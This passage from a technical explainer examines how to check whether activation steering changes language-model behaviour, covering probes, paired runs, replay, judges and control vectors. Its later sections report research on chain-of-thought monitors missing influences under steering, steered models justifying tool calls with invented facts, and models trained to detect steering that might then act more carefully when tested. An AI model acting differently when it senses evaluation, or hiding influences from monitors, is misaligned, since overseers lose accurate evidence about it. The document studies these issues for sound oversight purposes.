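To judge the steering, an operator therefore needs at least one measurement that steering can affect, and a reason to think the measurement changed because the behaviour changed.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, decide whether to call a software tool. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, and the unsteered model correctly replied that it couldn't play music. When the researchers added a vector for tool use, the model set the volume to 100. A probe at or below the steering layer, reading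 before the vector was added, would give 0.16 in both runs. That reading forecasts the unsteered run well but contains no information about what the vector did.

Early readings in later forward passes carry some information about the steering, because steering helped to choose the words those passes process. But anyone can read those words directly.

An early reading can also be used to predict the effect of steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three open models towards answering "I don't know" on 4,000 factual questions. Before steering, they collected six answers to each question, one by always choosing the top-scoring token and five by random sampling. They called an error uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated the wrong answer, and confident if at least four did. Both groups exclude questions with a correct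 answer among the six. Steering increased the share of uncertain errors that became "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, respectively, but the increases for confident errors were only 5, 4 and 2 points.

A probe on the last prompt token flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 points more often than confident ones, so it partly predicted where steering would work. Steering only the flagged questions converted more uncertain errors than steering every question, for the same number of correct answers lost (29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma).

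But Sadeghi and Becker could establish this only by checking the steered answers. If a software fault switched the steering off, the probe would still flag the same questions and the operator's forecast would not change.

### Scores that move by construction

Suppose an operator steers along v and then checks the result with a probe that reads along v at the same layer. By the shift formula, the score rises by α(v·v), which is positive for any positive α. If v has length 3 and α is 1, the score rises by 9. It would still rise by 9 if someone disconnected every later layer from the output, so the rise can't be evidence that the model behaves differently. The test is circular because the operator adds v and then counts having more of v in the activation as success.

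The circularity is harder to spot when the probe has its own direction w, distinct from the steering vector v. If both are built from the same examples, they usually overlap, so adding αv still shifts the probe's score by α(w·v) before any later layer has processed the change. Moving the probe to a later layer doesn't remove this term.

Tuning can make the problem worse. An operator who tries 20 vectors of equal length and keeps the one that moves the probe most has selected the one most closely aligned with w. That vector may not be the one that changes the model's replies most.

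None of this would matter much if the best direction for detecting a property were also the best direction for changing it. A rise in the score would then be a reasonable proxy for a change in behaviour, at least for comparing vectors. Only tests on real models can show whether the two directions are the same.

### The best probe is usually not the best steering vector

There is a statistical reason to expect the two to differ. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and true statements average 2 higher than false ones in the first and 1 higher in the second. Within each group, the dimensions vary independently, with a variance of 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

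The mean difference is (2, 1). The best linear probe divides the difference in each dimension by that dimension's variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), so it relies almost entirely on the low-variance second dimension. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.55. If the model's answers respond only to movement along the mean difference, a push along the probe's direction changes them 55% as much as an equally long push along the mean difference. But the probe's score rises 1.8 times as much for the push along its own direction, so it ranks the two pushes in the opposite order.

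Sadeghi and Becker tested how far this holds in real models. They built a series of directions between the two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the groups (how much activations vary when the property stays the same), I is the identity matrix, and λ is in units of τ, the average variance per dimension. A small λ corrects strongly for the noisy dimensions, as the probe in the example does. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the direction approaches Δμ.

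They used each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector, for truthfulness and for sentiment, in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, they measured how far steering moved the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one, and for sentiment, they measured the odds of positive against negative words. A longer steering vector usually has larger effects of every kind, so they compared all the directions at the same side effect, a small fixed change in the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences.

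In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes had λ close to τ and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The plain mean difference reached an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. The best steering vectors were much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ.

For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ moved the model's preference only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. Directions at the probe end of the series had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. By the shift formula, a push along one of these probe directions raises the probe's own score roughly two to four times as much as an equally long push along the mean difference. An operator who chose the truthfulness vector by the probe's score would have picked the one that moved the model's preference less.

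Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. This count is slightly generous because their rule allows the two ranges to overlap, as they did in four of the 59. The ranges were clearly apart in the other 55.

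The amount of steering effect lost by using the probe's direction is less stable than the separation itself. For sentiment, the best probe initially steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect). However, the probe had read longer extracts from reviews, while steering acted on a short opening followed by a fixed phrase. When both used the same text, the direction at λ = τ had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts had the opposite result, and this direction steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. This is probably because the matched version dropped an instruction from the prompt, which cut the mean difference's own effect to about a third.

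The study has two other limitations. A shift in the model's preference between two answers doesn't necessarily change which one it gives. The directions also came from a formula, and a probe trained in the usual way may give a different direction.

Bajwa and Poesio did use trained probes when they found that, for deception and high stakes, logistic regression was better at detecting and mass-mean directions were better at steering. On new kinds of data, the best detectors reached AUROCs of 0.722 for deception and 0.774 for high stakes.

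One result shows how misleading a circular score could be. In the AI Liar test set, the assistant's words are identical in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the situation described beforehand differs. A logistic-regression probe separated the two versions with an AUROC above 0.95. Adding such a direction to the activations must raise the score along it at the steered layer. But steering at α = 2 made the model slightly less likely to call the honest transcripts deceptive, which is the opposite of the intended effect. The decrease was 9% of the gap between the two versions.

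Sycophancy was the exception to the usual pattern. The best detector was a mass-mean direction computed from the last token, with an AUROC of 0.879 on new data. The best steering vector came from a form of logistic regression that learns which tokens to weight most. The training data may explain this, because the replies followed a template and differed mostly in their final word, so directions that averaged over the whole reply diluted the difference. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token direction, so the best detector of sycophancy might also have been the best steering vector. The same direction may be best at both detecting and steering some behaviours, but an operator would have to measure the model's behaviour to find out which.

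### Later measurements can disagree

An operator who avoids a circular score must still choose what to measure. Bajwa and Poesio evaluated every vector in two ways. The model gave a yes-or-no judgement of a steered transcript, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the steered model's own replies from 1 to 10.

The table gives results for mass-mean steering on new kinds of data. A shift of 100% means steering moved the yes-or-no answer from its average without the behaviour to its average with it.

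| Test | Strength α | Shift in the yes-or-no answer | Rating of the model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in role-play | 2 | 35% | Within 1.3 points of the unsteered 6.7 |
| High stakes in real conversations | 2 | 134% | From 1.67 to 2.38 |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | 1 | −92% | From about 1 to 9.42 |

For deception and high stakes, steering changed how the model judged a transcript much more than it changed what the model wrote. For sycophancy, the two measures moved in opposite directions. An operator relying on the yes-or-no answer would conclude that the vector had made the model less sycophantic, while one relying on the ratings would conclude that it had made the model almost as sycophantic as possible.

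The ratings aren't clearly more reliable than the yes-or-no answers. At the same setting, the replies scored 4.17 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 9.21 at half the strength, so some replies the rater considered sycophantic may have been close to nonsense. Each average comes from 24 replies, and nobody checked the ratings against human judgement. The two measures did agree on examples similar to the training data, where steering towards high stakes raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54.

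Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the right measure depends on the task, because monitoring is about how the model perceives a situation, while intervention is about what the model does. The operator of the refusal chatbot wants to change its replies, so the replies are the more relevant evidence.

### Steering changes the reasoning a model gives

Developers already use other language models to monitor a reasoning model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of an undisclosed influence. Similar monitoring could help check what steering did, but the steered model writes its own chain of thought, so steering can affect the text that the monitor relies on.

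Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, report an exploratory test in which steering lowered the share of cases where a monitor found the real influence on a model's choice from 90.0% (18 of 20) to 63.2% (12 of 19). Chance could explain a difference this small. It was the largest fall among six vectors, and it didn't recur in a second kind of task. The test is a reason to check a monitor on steered text before trusting it there, but it doesn't show that steering usually hides an influence.

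The tool-call experiments provide more evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B towards and away from calling a tool, using 100 new examples for each direction on each of two benchmarks. At the strongest settings, steering reversed the decision in 11–79% of cases. Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, with similar activation sizes, reversed no decisions. When the decision changed, the reasoning was 5–102% longer on average than in the unsteered run.

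Two other language models then compared each steered response with the unsteered one and put the change into one of six categories. On one benchmark, steering made Qwen call a tool in 62 cases where it otherwise wouldn't have, and the two raters agreed on the category in 58 of them. In 53 of those, the steered response justified the call with invented facts, default values or user intentions. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

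In the "Baby Shark" case, for example, the model noted that the user wanted music and that the tool only changed the volume, then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. A monitor could detect that this is a bad argument, but nothing in the argument indicates that a steering vector caused it.

Steering away from tools had a different effect. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model searched for one. The steered model's output was a long deliberation over whether the city's name needed a state after it, followed by a request for more information. The raters agreed on 27 cases of this kind from the same benchmark and classified 18 of them as excessive deliberation, although this response looks like ordinary caution.

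Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret these results as rationalisation, in which the model settles on an action first and then finds reasons for it. Their design can't fully establish this order. They kept adding the vector while the model reasoned, so the vector may have changed the reasoning directly, and the changed reasoning may have led to the new decision. The raters also knew which response was steered and in which direction, which could have influenced their choice of category.

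On either account, the record of whether the model called the tool is better evidence than the model's explanation, because the operator's software logs the call. But a changed action doesn't show that the vector worked for the intended reason. When Sadeghi and Becker pushed their models in a random direction with the same side effect, the rate at which uncertain errors became "I don't know" still rose by 7, 9 and 1 points, so such tests need controls.

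### Models can learn to notice steering

Steering might also affect behaviour by giving the model a sign that someone is interfering with it. *Steering Awareness* first asks whether the network has enough information to detect an added vector, and uses a standard signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here Σ describes how activations at the steering point normally vary between similar prompts. The best linear detector of v scores an activation by its dot product with w = Σ⁻¹v. By the shift formula, steering changes this score by α(w·v) = α vᵀΣ⁻¹v. Across similar prompts, the score normally has standard deviation √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). Dividing the shift by this standard deviation gives the ratio α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

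If v lies along one independent dimension, the ratio is the length of the added vector divided by the standard deviation in that dimension. Adding a vector of length 4 gives a ratio of 1 where activations have a standard deviation of 4, and a ratio of 4 where they have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold that gives false alarms in 5% of unsteered cases, the best detector would catch steering 26% of the time when the ratio is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 4.

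Steering cannot shift a linear probe at the steering layer by more of the probe's own standard deviations than the SNR. If steering moves an operator's probe by four standard deviations, the SNR must be at least 4, so the added vector is easy to detect in principle. These calculations assume that activations follow a normal distribution and that the detector knows the expected activation for the prompt. Even if the activations contain enough information to detect the vector, a model may not use it.

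To find out whether models could learn to use it, the researchers fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They added vectors for 500 concepts, such as London, about two-thirds of the way through the network and trained the models to report them. Other training examples contained random noise, no vector, or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models reported a vector when none had been added. As the formula predicts, detection rose sharply with strength, from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2 in Gemma 2 9B.

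This was a trained ability. Before fine-tuning, the same Qwen model detected 7.9% of the vectors, and no other model did much better. The paper also cites reports that some models can detect added vectors without such training, though not reliably. Fine-tuning worked less well on some models, such as Llama 3 8B, which reached only 43.3%.

The training hadn't taught the models to detect interference in general. When the researchers built vectors by other methods and gave them the same length, detection depended on how closely each vector's direction matched that of a vector built by the training method. The detection rate ranged from 96% for close matches to about 1% for vectors from principal component analysis, which picks out the direction of greatest variation. An ordinary model steered with a refusal vector may well have no comparable ability, and a trained model could miss the vector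 if it pointed in an unfamiliar direction.

A model that detects steering has information it didn't have when unsteered, so its reply may reflect both the vector's direct effect and a reaction to being steered. Suppose an evaluator steers a model to stop it recognising tests, in order to see how it would behave in real use. If the model detects the vector, it has a new sign that it is being tested and might behave more carefully than it would with real users. The evaluator would then mistake this caution for the model's normal behaviour. *Steering Awareness* raises this possibility but doesn't show that any model has acted this way.

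The reaction doesn't have to be resistance. On 150 factual questions, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often in the fine-tuned models than in the originals. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and an incoherent reply doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer. Even without steering, the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the original. Comparing the fine-tuned models with the originals therefore can't isolate the effect of noticing the steering.

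McKenzie and colleagues observed restarts in Llama-3.3-70B, which had no such training. Those restarts aren't clear evidence of noticing either, because the off-topic text alone could cause them.

An early reading can't register the model noticing the steering in the pass where that happens. In the fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the researchers added concept vectors at layer 28 and tracked the resulting changes through the later layers. The changes from different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction, with their cosine similarity to it rising from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41. All of this happens after the early reading, and early readings in later passes can reflect it only if it changes what the model writes.

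## Ways to keep measurement separate from steering

An operator can take a second measurement from an unsteered copy of the model, the finished text, or something outside the network. The steering vector doesn't directly distort these measurements, but they can still change for the wrong reason, so the operator also needs controls.

### Paired runs

Suppose the refusal chatbot, which steers the output of layer 16, has its best probe at layer 20. In a paired run, the software copies the residual stream at layer 16 just before steering. It adds the refusal vector to one copy, leaves the other unchanged, and sends both through the later layers. The steered copy's scores determine the next token, and both copies continue from that token. Layers 1 to 16 run only once because steering can't affect them on a fixed text.

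The unsteered copy needs its own cache above layer 16. If it attended to the steered copy's entries, the earlier steering would affect its activations. With separate caches, all its activations match what the unsteered model would compute on the same text. The layer-20 probe then meets the same-text standard even though it reads above the steering layer.

In a model with N layers and steering at layer L, the second copy runs N − L extra layers for each token. The extra computation, as a share of an ordinary pass, is

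(N − L) / N

In a 32-layer model steered after layer 16, running an unsteered copy of the later layers adds 16/32, or 50%, to the computation. The second cache covers the same layers, so it adds up to 50% to cache memory. If steering begins with the reply, the two copies can share the prompt's cache entries. An operator who needs only the layer-20 score can stop the unsteered copy there, which cuts the extra computation to 4/32, or 12.5%. Steering at an earlier layer requires more extra computation for a full second copy, rising to 81% when the steering layer is 6 and 100% when the method edits the cache at every layer.

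Running the unsteered copy to the last layer also gives its next-token probabilities. Suppose the steered copy assigns "Sorry" a probability of 0.90 as the first word of a reply, and the unsteered copy assigns it 0.15. This difference is evidence about the model's output, so it isn't circular.

The comparison misses effects that have already reached the text. Once the reply begins with "Sorry", the steered and unsteered copies may both predict a refusal and differ very little. An operator who looked only at the tenth token could conclude that the vector had no effect, even though it had determined the whole reply. Measuring that effect requires a separate reply from the unsteered model.

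### Predicting success from the difference

SteerBoost, a method from Fan and colleagues, compares steered with unsteered activations without keeping two copies of the model running. The model writes a few tokens under steering, then processes the prompt and those tokens again in one unsteered pass. The text is the same in both passes, so any difference between the activations comes from the steering.

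SteerBoost makes the comparison at the same four tokens and seven layers as the single-state probes. At each point it computes four numbers:

- the cosine similarity between the steered activation and the steering vector
- the length of the difference between the steered and unsteered activations
- the cosine similarity between the two activations
- the cosine similarity between their difference and the steering vector

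It also tracks how the last three change from token to token and includes the steering strength and the vector's length. A set of decision trees then predicts whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong.

At the steering layer, the steered and unsteered activations differ by exactly αv, the scaled steering vector, so the direction of the difference can't help predict the outcome. That direction can only be informative at later layers, which have responded to the vector.

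The training and test data contain 1.42 million steered replies, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and two ways of making the steering vector. GPT-5-nano labelled the outcomes. On a sample of 600 replies, its labels agreed well with human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The table gives macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for difference-in-means vectors.

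| Concepts and inputs | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the training data, all inputs | 79.9 | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| Concepts in the training data, only the strength and the vector's length | 69.7 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| New concepts, all inputs | 70.3 | 68.8 | 72.4 |
| New concepts, only the four comparisons | 72.4 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| New concepts, only the strength and the vector's length | 56.2 | 52.0 | 64.1 |

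For familiar concepts in Llama, the activations added only 1.5 points to what the strength and the vector's length already predicted. The results on new concepts are better evidence for the method because the activations added 8 to 17 points there. The four comparisons alone did about as well as everything combined, or slightly better. The second type of vector, taken from a trained probe, scored lower, at 65 to 69 on new concepts.

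SteerBoost correctly classified 87–93% of the cases where steering was too strong, but it misclassified 20–37% of the successful cases as steering that was too weak. It would therefore be more useful for stopping a reply that is about to become nonsense than for confirming that steering worked.

Fan and colleagues used it mainly to choose a steering strength. They ranked the candidate strengths for each prompt and generated full replies for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every candidate, with about 11% of the generated tokens. Success was still judged on the complete reply. They tested only models of up to about 3 billion parameters, so the scores may not carry over to a safety monitor on a large model.

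### Replaying the finished text

If the operator doesn't need the score during generation, replaying the text is simpler. The software stores the tokens and later runs them through the unsteered model with the same system prompt and chat formatting. This meets the same-text standard at every layer. The software should store tokens rather than text, because tokenizing the text again may split it differently.

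A full replay repeats the computation of all 32 layers. A replay for a probe at layer 20 can stop there, after 62.5% of that computation. Replay takes more computation than a paired run, but the model can process all the tokens in parallel and needs no second cache while it is generating text. The operator can also replay only some conversations, and replaying one in twenty would add at most about 5% to the total layer computation.

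Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, studied what a monitor loses without the activations from the original run. They asked four open models of 12 to 32 billion parameters who was at fault in stories from an online forum, and included a hint from the user about the answer. They kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer. A monitor then had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

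The monitor is a small set of extra weights that switch on after the conversation ends. It produces a yes-or-no answer by attending to the conversation's cache. In Qwen3-14B, monitors trained on caches rebuilt by replay performed almost identically to those trained on live caches. This is expected, because nobody had steered the model and an exact replay repeats the same computation. The researchers also kept the software versions, number format and batch size the same to limit rounding differences.

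For convenience, they used exact replays as the "original" condition in their main comparison. They then changed the text or its setting, trained a new monitor on each version, and tested how well each monitor predicted what the model had done in the original run.

| What the model processed | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| The original tokens | 0.96–0.98 |
| The same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
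| The same text quoted inside a single user message | 0.95–0.97 |
| A paraphrase of the story | 0.87–0.91 |

The best altered version was at most 0.014 behind the original, so pasting a transcript into a new prompt loses little on average. This gap comes from changing the format or setting, and an exact replay would avoid it. Paraphrasing lost 0.07 to 0.10. However, every monitor did worse when a paraphrase changed what the model would have answered without the hint, and the original tokens often had a larger advantage in these cases.

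In another test, more relevant to steering, Oldfield and colleagues added a fixed random vector to Qwen3-14B about two-thirds of the way through the network, at the token where the model gave its answer. They chose the vector's sign at random, so the text contained no information about it. Monitors trained on the resulting caches could still identify the sign.

An unsteered replay of the same text would produce the same cache for both signs of the vector, so a monitor that used it could only guess between them. This replay omits any effects the vector had inside the network that didn't change the text. That suits a baseline, which should exclude the vector, but an auditor can't use an unsteered replay to tell whether someone steered the model unless the steering changed the text. If the system logged the vector, its strength and where it was applied, the auditor can replay the text with the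 steering on and recover the original activations, up to rounding.

### Swapping the text

A replay removes the vector and keeps the text. Swapping the text as well lets us vary the text and the vector separately. As before, x is the text written under steering, y is the unsteered model's own text, and s₀ is a score with the vector off. Let s₁ be a score with the vector on.

| | Vector off | Vector on |
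|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model's text | s₀(y) | s₁(y) |
| Text written under steering | s₀(x) | s₁(x) |

The difference between the two rows is the effect of the text, and the difference between the two columns is the effect of the vector. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.2 in the top row and 0.9 and 0.6 in the bottom row, the vector lowers the score by 0.8 on one text and by only 0.3 on the other, so its effect can't be summarised in a single number. The operator can get all four scores by taking one reply from each version of the model and replaying both replies through both versions.

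To study behaviour instead of scores, the operator can start a reply with inserted text and let the model continue. McKenzie and colleagues did this in their self-correction experiment, where the unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases and the steered model in 2–3%. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts led to a better answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's.

The off-topic words alone were enough to cause a restart, and the vector seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. A monitor would therefore be unreliable if it treated a restart as evidence that the model had detected the vector.

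The comparison is only partly matched because the steered model wrote its own openings instead of continuing the ones given to the unsteered model, and the researchers didn't keep the steered model's results for each length. A matched test would give both versions the same openings. The mismatch affects the estimate of the vector's effect, but not the finding that text alone can trigger a restart.

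In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues kept the vector on and changed the text. Continuations scored 8.7 for relevance when the model started with no inserted text, and 30.4 when it started with on-topic text from an unsteered run. Text written after the model corrected itself scored 54.5. On-topic words therefore accounted for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from a change in the model's activations. Some of it may also come from selection, because the 447 episodes appear to include only cases where the correction had already improved the answer.

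### Measuring outside the network

A sensor outside the network can detect the steering vector only if the vector changes what the system does. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used measurements from outside the network to control steering in a robot. Their main model, OpenVLA, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They steered it by overriding the activations of 10 neurons associated with words for movement, such as "up".

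Their PID controller sets the strength of the override from the arm's measured height. The target is twice the starting height, and the error is the target minus the current height. If the arm starts at 0.5 metres and has reached 0.7, the error is 0.3. They set K_P to 4, so the proportional term is 1.2, and the controller adds the other two terms to get the strength. This controller responds to live measurements, whereas PID Steering fixes its corrections in advance.

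The model processes each moment separately, so no cache carries the steering forward. Earlier steering still affects later inputs by changing the arm's position, much as steered text affects later activation readings in a chatbot. The measured height is correct for the arm's actual position, but it isn't the height the arm would have reached without steering.

With the override fixed at its highest setting, the average success rate across four groups of simulated tasks fell from 71.4% to 27.4%, compared with 71% under the PID controller. But with the controller, the arm's average height stayed within 4 millimetres of its unsteered value in every group, so the controller may have preserved success largely by having little effect. The external measurement shows this, whereas a probe on the overridden neurons would have registered the steering whether or not the arm moved. Results were better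 on another benchmark, BridgeData V2, where a measure of how far and how long the arm stayed above a set height rose by 21% and success rose from 40% to 46%.

Babu and colleagues also trained a controller with reinforcement learning, and it lacks this separation. Its training reward included height, but when it runs, its inputs are the activations of the neurons it steers, its previous settings and the time elapsed. An operator would still need to measure height separately to check it.

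A sensor can also miss a failure because it measures only part of what happens. In one example, fixed steering raised the robot's arm so far that a mug hit the top of a microwave. Measured by height alone, this would have looked like a success, so the researchers also recorded whether the robot completed the task. For a software agent, the equivalent measurements are logged tool calls, changed files and the results of tests that the agent can't edit.

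### Independent judges

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to an external sensor is a person or another model that reads only the reply. The steering vector isn't applied to this judge, so it can influence the verdict only through the words of the reply. The yes-or-no judgements in Bajwa and Poesio's experiments aren't independent in this way, because the steered model made them.

Using a judge requires another reading of every reply, and the main weakness is the judge's errors. McKenzie and colleagues had five language models grade the same 1,000 replies. The models agreed 90–96% of the time on whether a reply contained an explicit restart. The researchers also tried a judge that looked for gradual recovery without an explicit restart. A person rated 40 of the replies without knowing this judge's scores. The replies that the judge had scored at least 8 out of 10 averaged only 3.3 in the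 person's ratings, and some of them had never gone off topic. The researchers didn't use this judge for any quantitative claim.

A judge should also not see clues about the steering. The instructions for the main judge in that study named the topic the vector steered towards, which may have influenced its relevance scores. An operator can reduce this risk by showing the judge steered and unsteered replies in random order, without labels. The unsteered replies also provide the own-text baseline.

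### Control vectors and changed answers

Adding a large vector in almost any direction may change a model's behaviour, so the operator should repeat the test with other vectors of the same length. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show why the choice of those vectors matters. They gave models examples of a task with the answers shuffled, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish translations. Then they added a vector that represented the task and measured how far the model moved towards the right answer. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the same effect as replacing the last token's activations at the steering layer and every later layer with those from a correctly matched prompt.

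In Llama, the translation vector scored 0.82, and four other vectors of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, a vector for changing verbs to the past tense scored 0.54, a random vector scored 0.18, and a vector for a different task scored at least 0.61. Comparing the past-tense vector only with the random one would have made it look specific to its task. A random vector is therefore too easy a control on its own, and the operator should also test vectors made for other behaviours.

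Random vectors are an even less informative control when the outcome is a probe score. In a residual stream with 3,584 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, with any fixed probe. Adding a random vector at the steering layer therefore moves the score only about 1.7% as much as adding an equally long vector along the probe's direction. Almost any vector related to the probe would move the score more than a random one, whether or not it changed behaviour.

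Shih and colleagues also found that the Qwen and Llama vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on shuffled and correct prompts. Scaled down to that length, the vectors had almost no effect (0.007 and 0.017). Replacing only the steering layer's activation with the one from the correct prompt also did almost nothing. The vectors changed the answer without recreating the activation that the model normally has there when it performs the task. These two settings were chosen because steering worked well in them, so other vectors may behave differently.

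The same paper includes a stricter test of whether a changed answer shows that the model used the edited state. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they edited the activation that represented part of the current state, without changing the written token. If the model used the edited state, its next answer should be the result of applying the next move to that state. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the answer generally changed to match, which wouldn't happen with a vector that merely made one answer more likely.

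An operator could try something similar with the refusal chatbot by adding the vector, then asking whether the request should go to a safety team or which part of it is dangerous. If the chatbot refuses but still describes the request as harmless, the vector may only be making refusals more likely. If its answers change consistently, the vector may have changed how the model represents the request, although this evidence is weaker than it would be in a task with exact rules.

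### Held-out probes

A held-out probe is trained on separate examples and isn't used to choose the steering vector, layer or strength. Holding it out prevents the operator from selecting a vector because it happens to raise that probe's score. Steering at strength α still shifts the score directly by α(w·v) whenever the probe direction w and the steering vector v overlap.

The operator can remove the direct shift by subtracting the part of the probe that lies along the steering vector:

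w′ = w − [(w·v) / (v·v)] v

Now w′·v = 0, so adding αv doesn't change the score at the steering layer. If that is the only steering layer, the probe gives the same reading there before and after steering. This could help when the software provides only the steered activations. In later layers the score can still change, as it can for any orthogonal probe.

The adjusted probe loses any information about the property that lies along v. If w and v have a cosine similarity of 0.35, w′ keeps 94% of w's length. At a similarity of 0.95, it keeps only 31%, and the operator would have to check whether it still detects anything. If the software allows it, an unadjusted probe that reads activations before steering is better.

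### The designs compared

The percentages for extra layer computation assume a model with 32 layers, steered at layer 16. A same-size control has no standard of its own because it supplements another measurement.

| Design | Standard it meets | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired run | Same-text, at every layer | 50% more layer computation, or 12.5% up to layer 20, and a second cache | Effects that already reached the text |
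| Replay | Same-text, at every layer | Up to 100% more layer computation for each text replayed | Effects that left no trace in the words; anything that happens before the replay |
| Swapped text | Same-text and own-text, with the vector off | A second reply and up to four replays | Inserted text may be unlike anything the model would write |
| External measurement | None for activations; captures the steering's effect on actions | A sensor or a log | Anything it doesn't measure |
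| Independent judge | None for activations; captures the steering's effect on the reply | Another reading of each reply | The judge's errors and any clues about the steering |
| Held-out probe, adjusted for v | Same-text at a single steering layer; none guaranteed above it | Separate training data | Information along v, and the later layers' response |
| Same-size vectors | None of its own | One repeat of the test for each vector | Random vectors may be too easy to beat |
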